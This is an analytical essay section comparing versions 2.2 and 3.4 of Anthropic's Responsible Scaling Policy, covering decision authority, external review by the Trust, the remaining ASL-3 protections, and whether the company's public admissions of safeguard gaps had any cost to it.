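### Who decides now

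Under version 3 of the policy, Anthropic no longer writes a Safeguards Report for each standard. Instead, it publishes Risk Reports, which assess all its publicly deployed models together, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it calls public but not binding. The table compares the May 2025 procedure with the one in version 3.4.

| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Before release, then at least yearly | A Risk Report every three to six months |
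| Final decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two people |
| Board and Trust | Informed before the company moves forward | Informed promptly after approval; must approve if the case relies heavily on comparison with other developers' risks |
| Outside review | Optional before a decision | Required in narrow cases, or if the Trust requests it |
| Staff access | Summaries for most; a fuller version for some | A fuller version for most; the complete text for at least 200 people |
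| Reports of noncompliance | To the Responsible Scaling Officer, or the board if they concern the officer | A choice of recipients, including an executive who doesn't report to the officer |
| Inadequate safeguards | Interim measures, withdrawal or deletion | No general duty to stop |

Most of the changes to internal scrutiny are improvements. Several hundred employees who know the systems may notice a weak argument that two executives missed, and they now have a safer way to report it. Reports also come more often. But the board and the Trust now generally hear about a decision after the executives have made it, and the executives no longer have to follow a fixed series of steps if the safeguards prove inadequate.

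Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause because it thought that if one careful company paused, developers with weaker protections would carry on and set the pace, which could make the world less safe. It now commits to delaying its work only if it is clearly ahead of all its competitors, or if every relevant competitor can make a strong argument that its own models are safe, in which case Anthropic has to match them. Both commitments apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace the company's research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause in other cases.

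Anthropic must commission a full outside review only if a Risk Report covers a model that is "highly capable" under the same definition, and the report's public version omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. If these rules had applied in May 2025, the redacted deployment safeguards report would probably have met the second condition, since it left out the details of the threat models. But Claude Opus 4 was far from able to replace the company's researchers, so Anthropic would not have needed a review. In February 2026, Anthropic said that none of its current models required one, although it was running pilots.

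The Trust can now fill this gap. Version 3.2, which took effect on 29 April 2026, lets it request an outside review of any Risk Report and approve the reviewers. They must not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there, and their organisation's success must not depend entirely on working with companies like Anthropic. Anthropic asks them whether the evidence is adequate, whether they disagree with any key claims, and whether the redactions are justified. Outsiders couldn't answer most of those questions about the 2025 reports.

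A review of this kind will usually come too late to affect the decision. Reviewers receive the report up to a week after the board and the Trust do, then have 30 days to comment, so the public might wait up to 37 days for the review after the board has seen the report. By then the executives have approved the report, and customers may already be using the models. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, and may later require this. The Trust can also ask for a private review, which the public would not see.

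### What remains of the ASL-3 protections

Version 3.4 still commits Anthropic to "maintain or improve" the ASL-3 protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind, Anthropic commits to protections that are at least as strong and cover more uses.

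Anthropic names classifiers, access controls for exempt customers, red-teaming, bug bounties, threat intelligence and "a number of noteworthy security controls", but not offline monitoring or rapid repair. The list isn't exhaustive, so a reader can't tell whether Anthropic could drop either of those two without breaking its promise.

The required level of protection is also unclear. The classifiers must be at least as robust as the "initial Constitutional Classifiers". That could mean the launch system, for which Anthropic published no figures from human testers at the time, or the research prototype of early 2025, which blocked too much harmless traffic to be practical. Anthropic also promised not to let its protections as a whole fall below their starting point, for which the policy links to the launch announcement, *Activating ASL3 Protections*. In that announcement, the company called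 its limits on outbound data preliminary.

Anthropic has some freedom to change individual measures. If a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic must either keep to the description or report any noteworthy change, usually in the next Risk Report. It should also make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk. The rule suits a field where defences go out of date quickly, and it gives outsiders regular accounts of what has changed, though often months later.

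### Did the admissions cost Anthropic anything?

One view is that a company loses nothing by admitting gaps if it also decides whether they matter. Anthropic acknowledged dozens of limitations in May 2025 and found that none of them, alone or together, prevented it from meeting the standard. It didn't say what kind of gap would have prevented it. Lovely noted in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that the United States had no binding regulations on frontier AI and that policies like Anthropic's were voluntary, so no regulator could overrule the decision. The admissions may have helped the company, since readers tend to trust an author who volunteers weaknesses.

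The opposing view is that outsiders could criticise the safeguards in detail largely because Anthropic published so much about them. Greenblatt built his criticism on a footnote and a changelog entry Anthropic had written. Anthropic also warned that its launch classifiers might be weaker than the ones in the public challenge, so readers knew to look for later figures, which suggested the warning was right. A competitor that had published a page of reassurance would have given its critics much less to work with, and companies will publish more reassurance of that kind if the public punishes them for candour.

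Both views are partly right. The admissions drew some criticism of Anthropic, and its staff could use them to argue for more work on the weak points. But there is no public sign that any of the admissions delayed the release of Claude Opus 4 or restricted its use.

An admission helps outsiders more when it is specific. Anthropic admitted that the classifiers covered only biological weapons, so anyone can ask whether they now cover chemical ones. It also admitted that the limits on outbound data were preliminary, but it gave no rate or target date, so outsiders had nothing to check later.

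Since Lovely wrote, California, New York and the European Union have begun to require large AI developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, as Anthropic noted in February 2026. Anthropic responds to those requirements through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, and the RSP remains voluntary.
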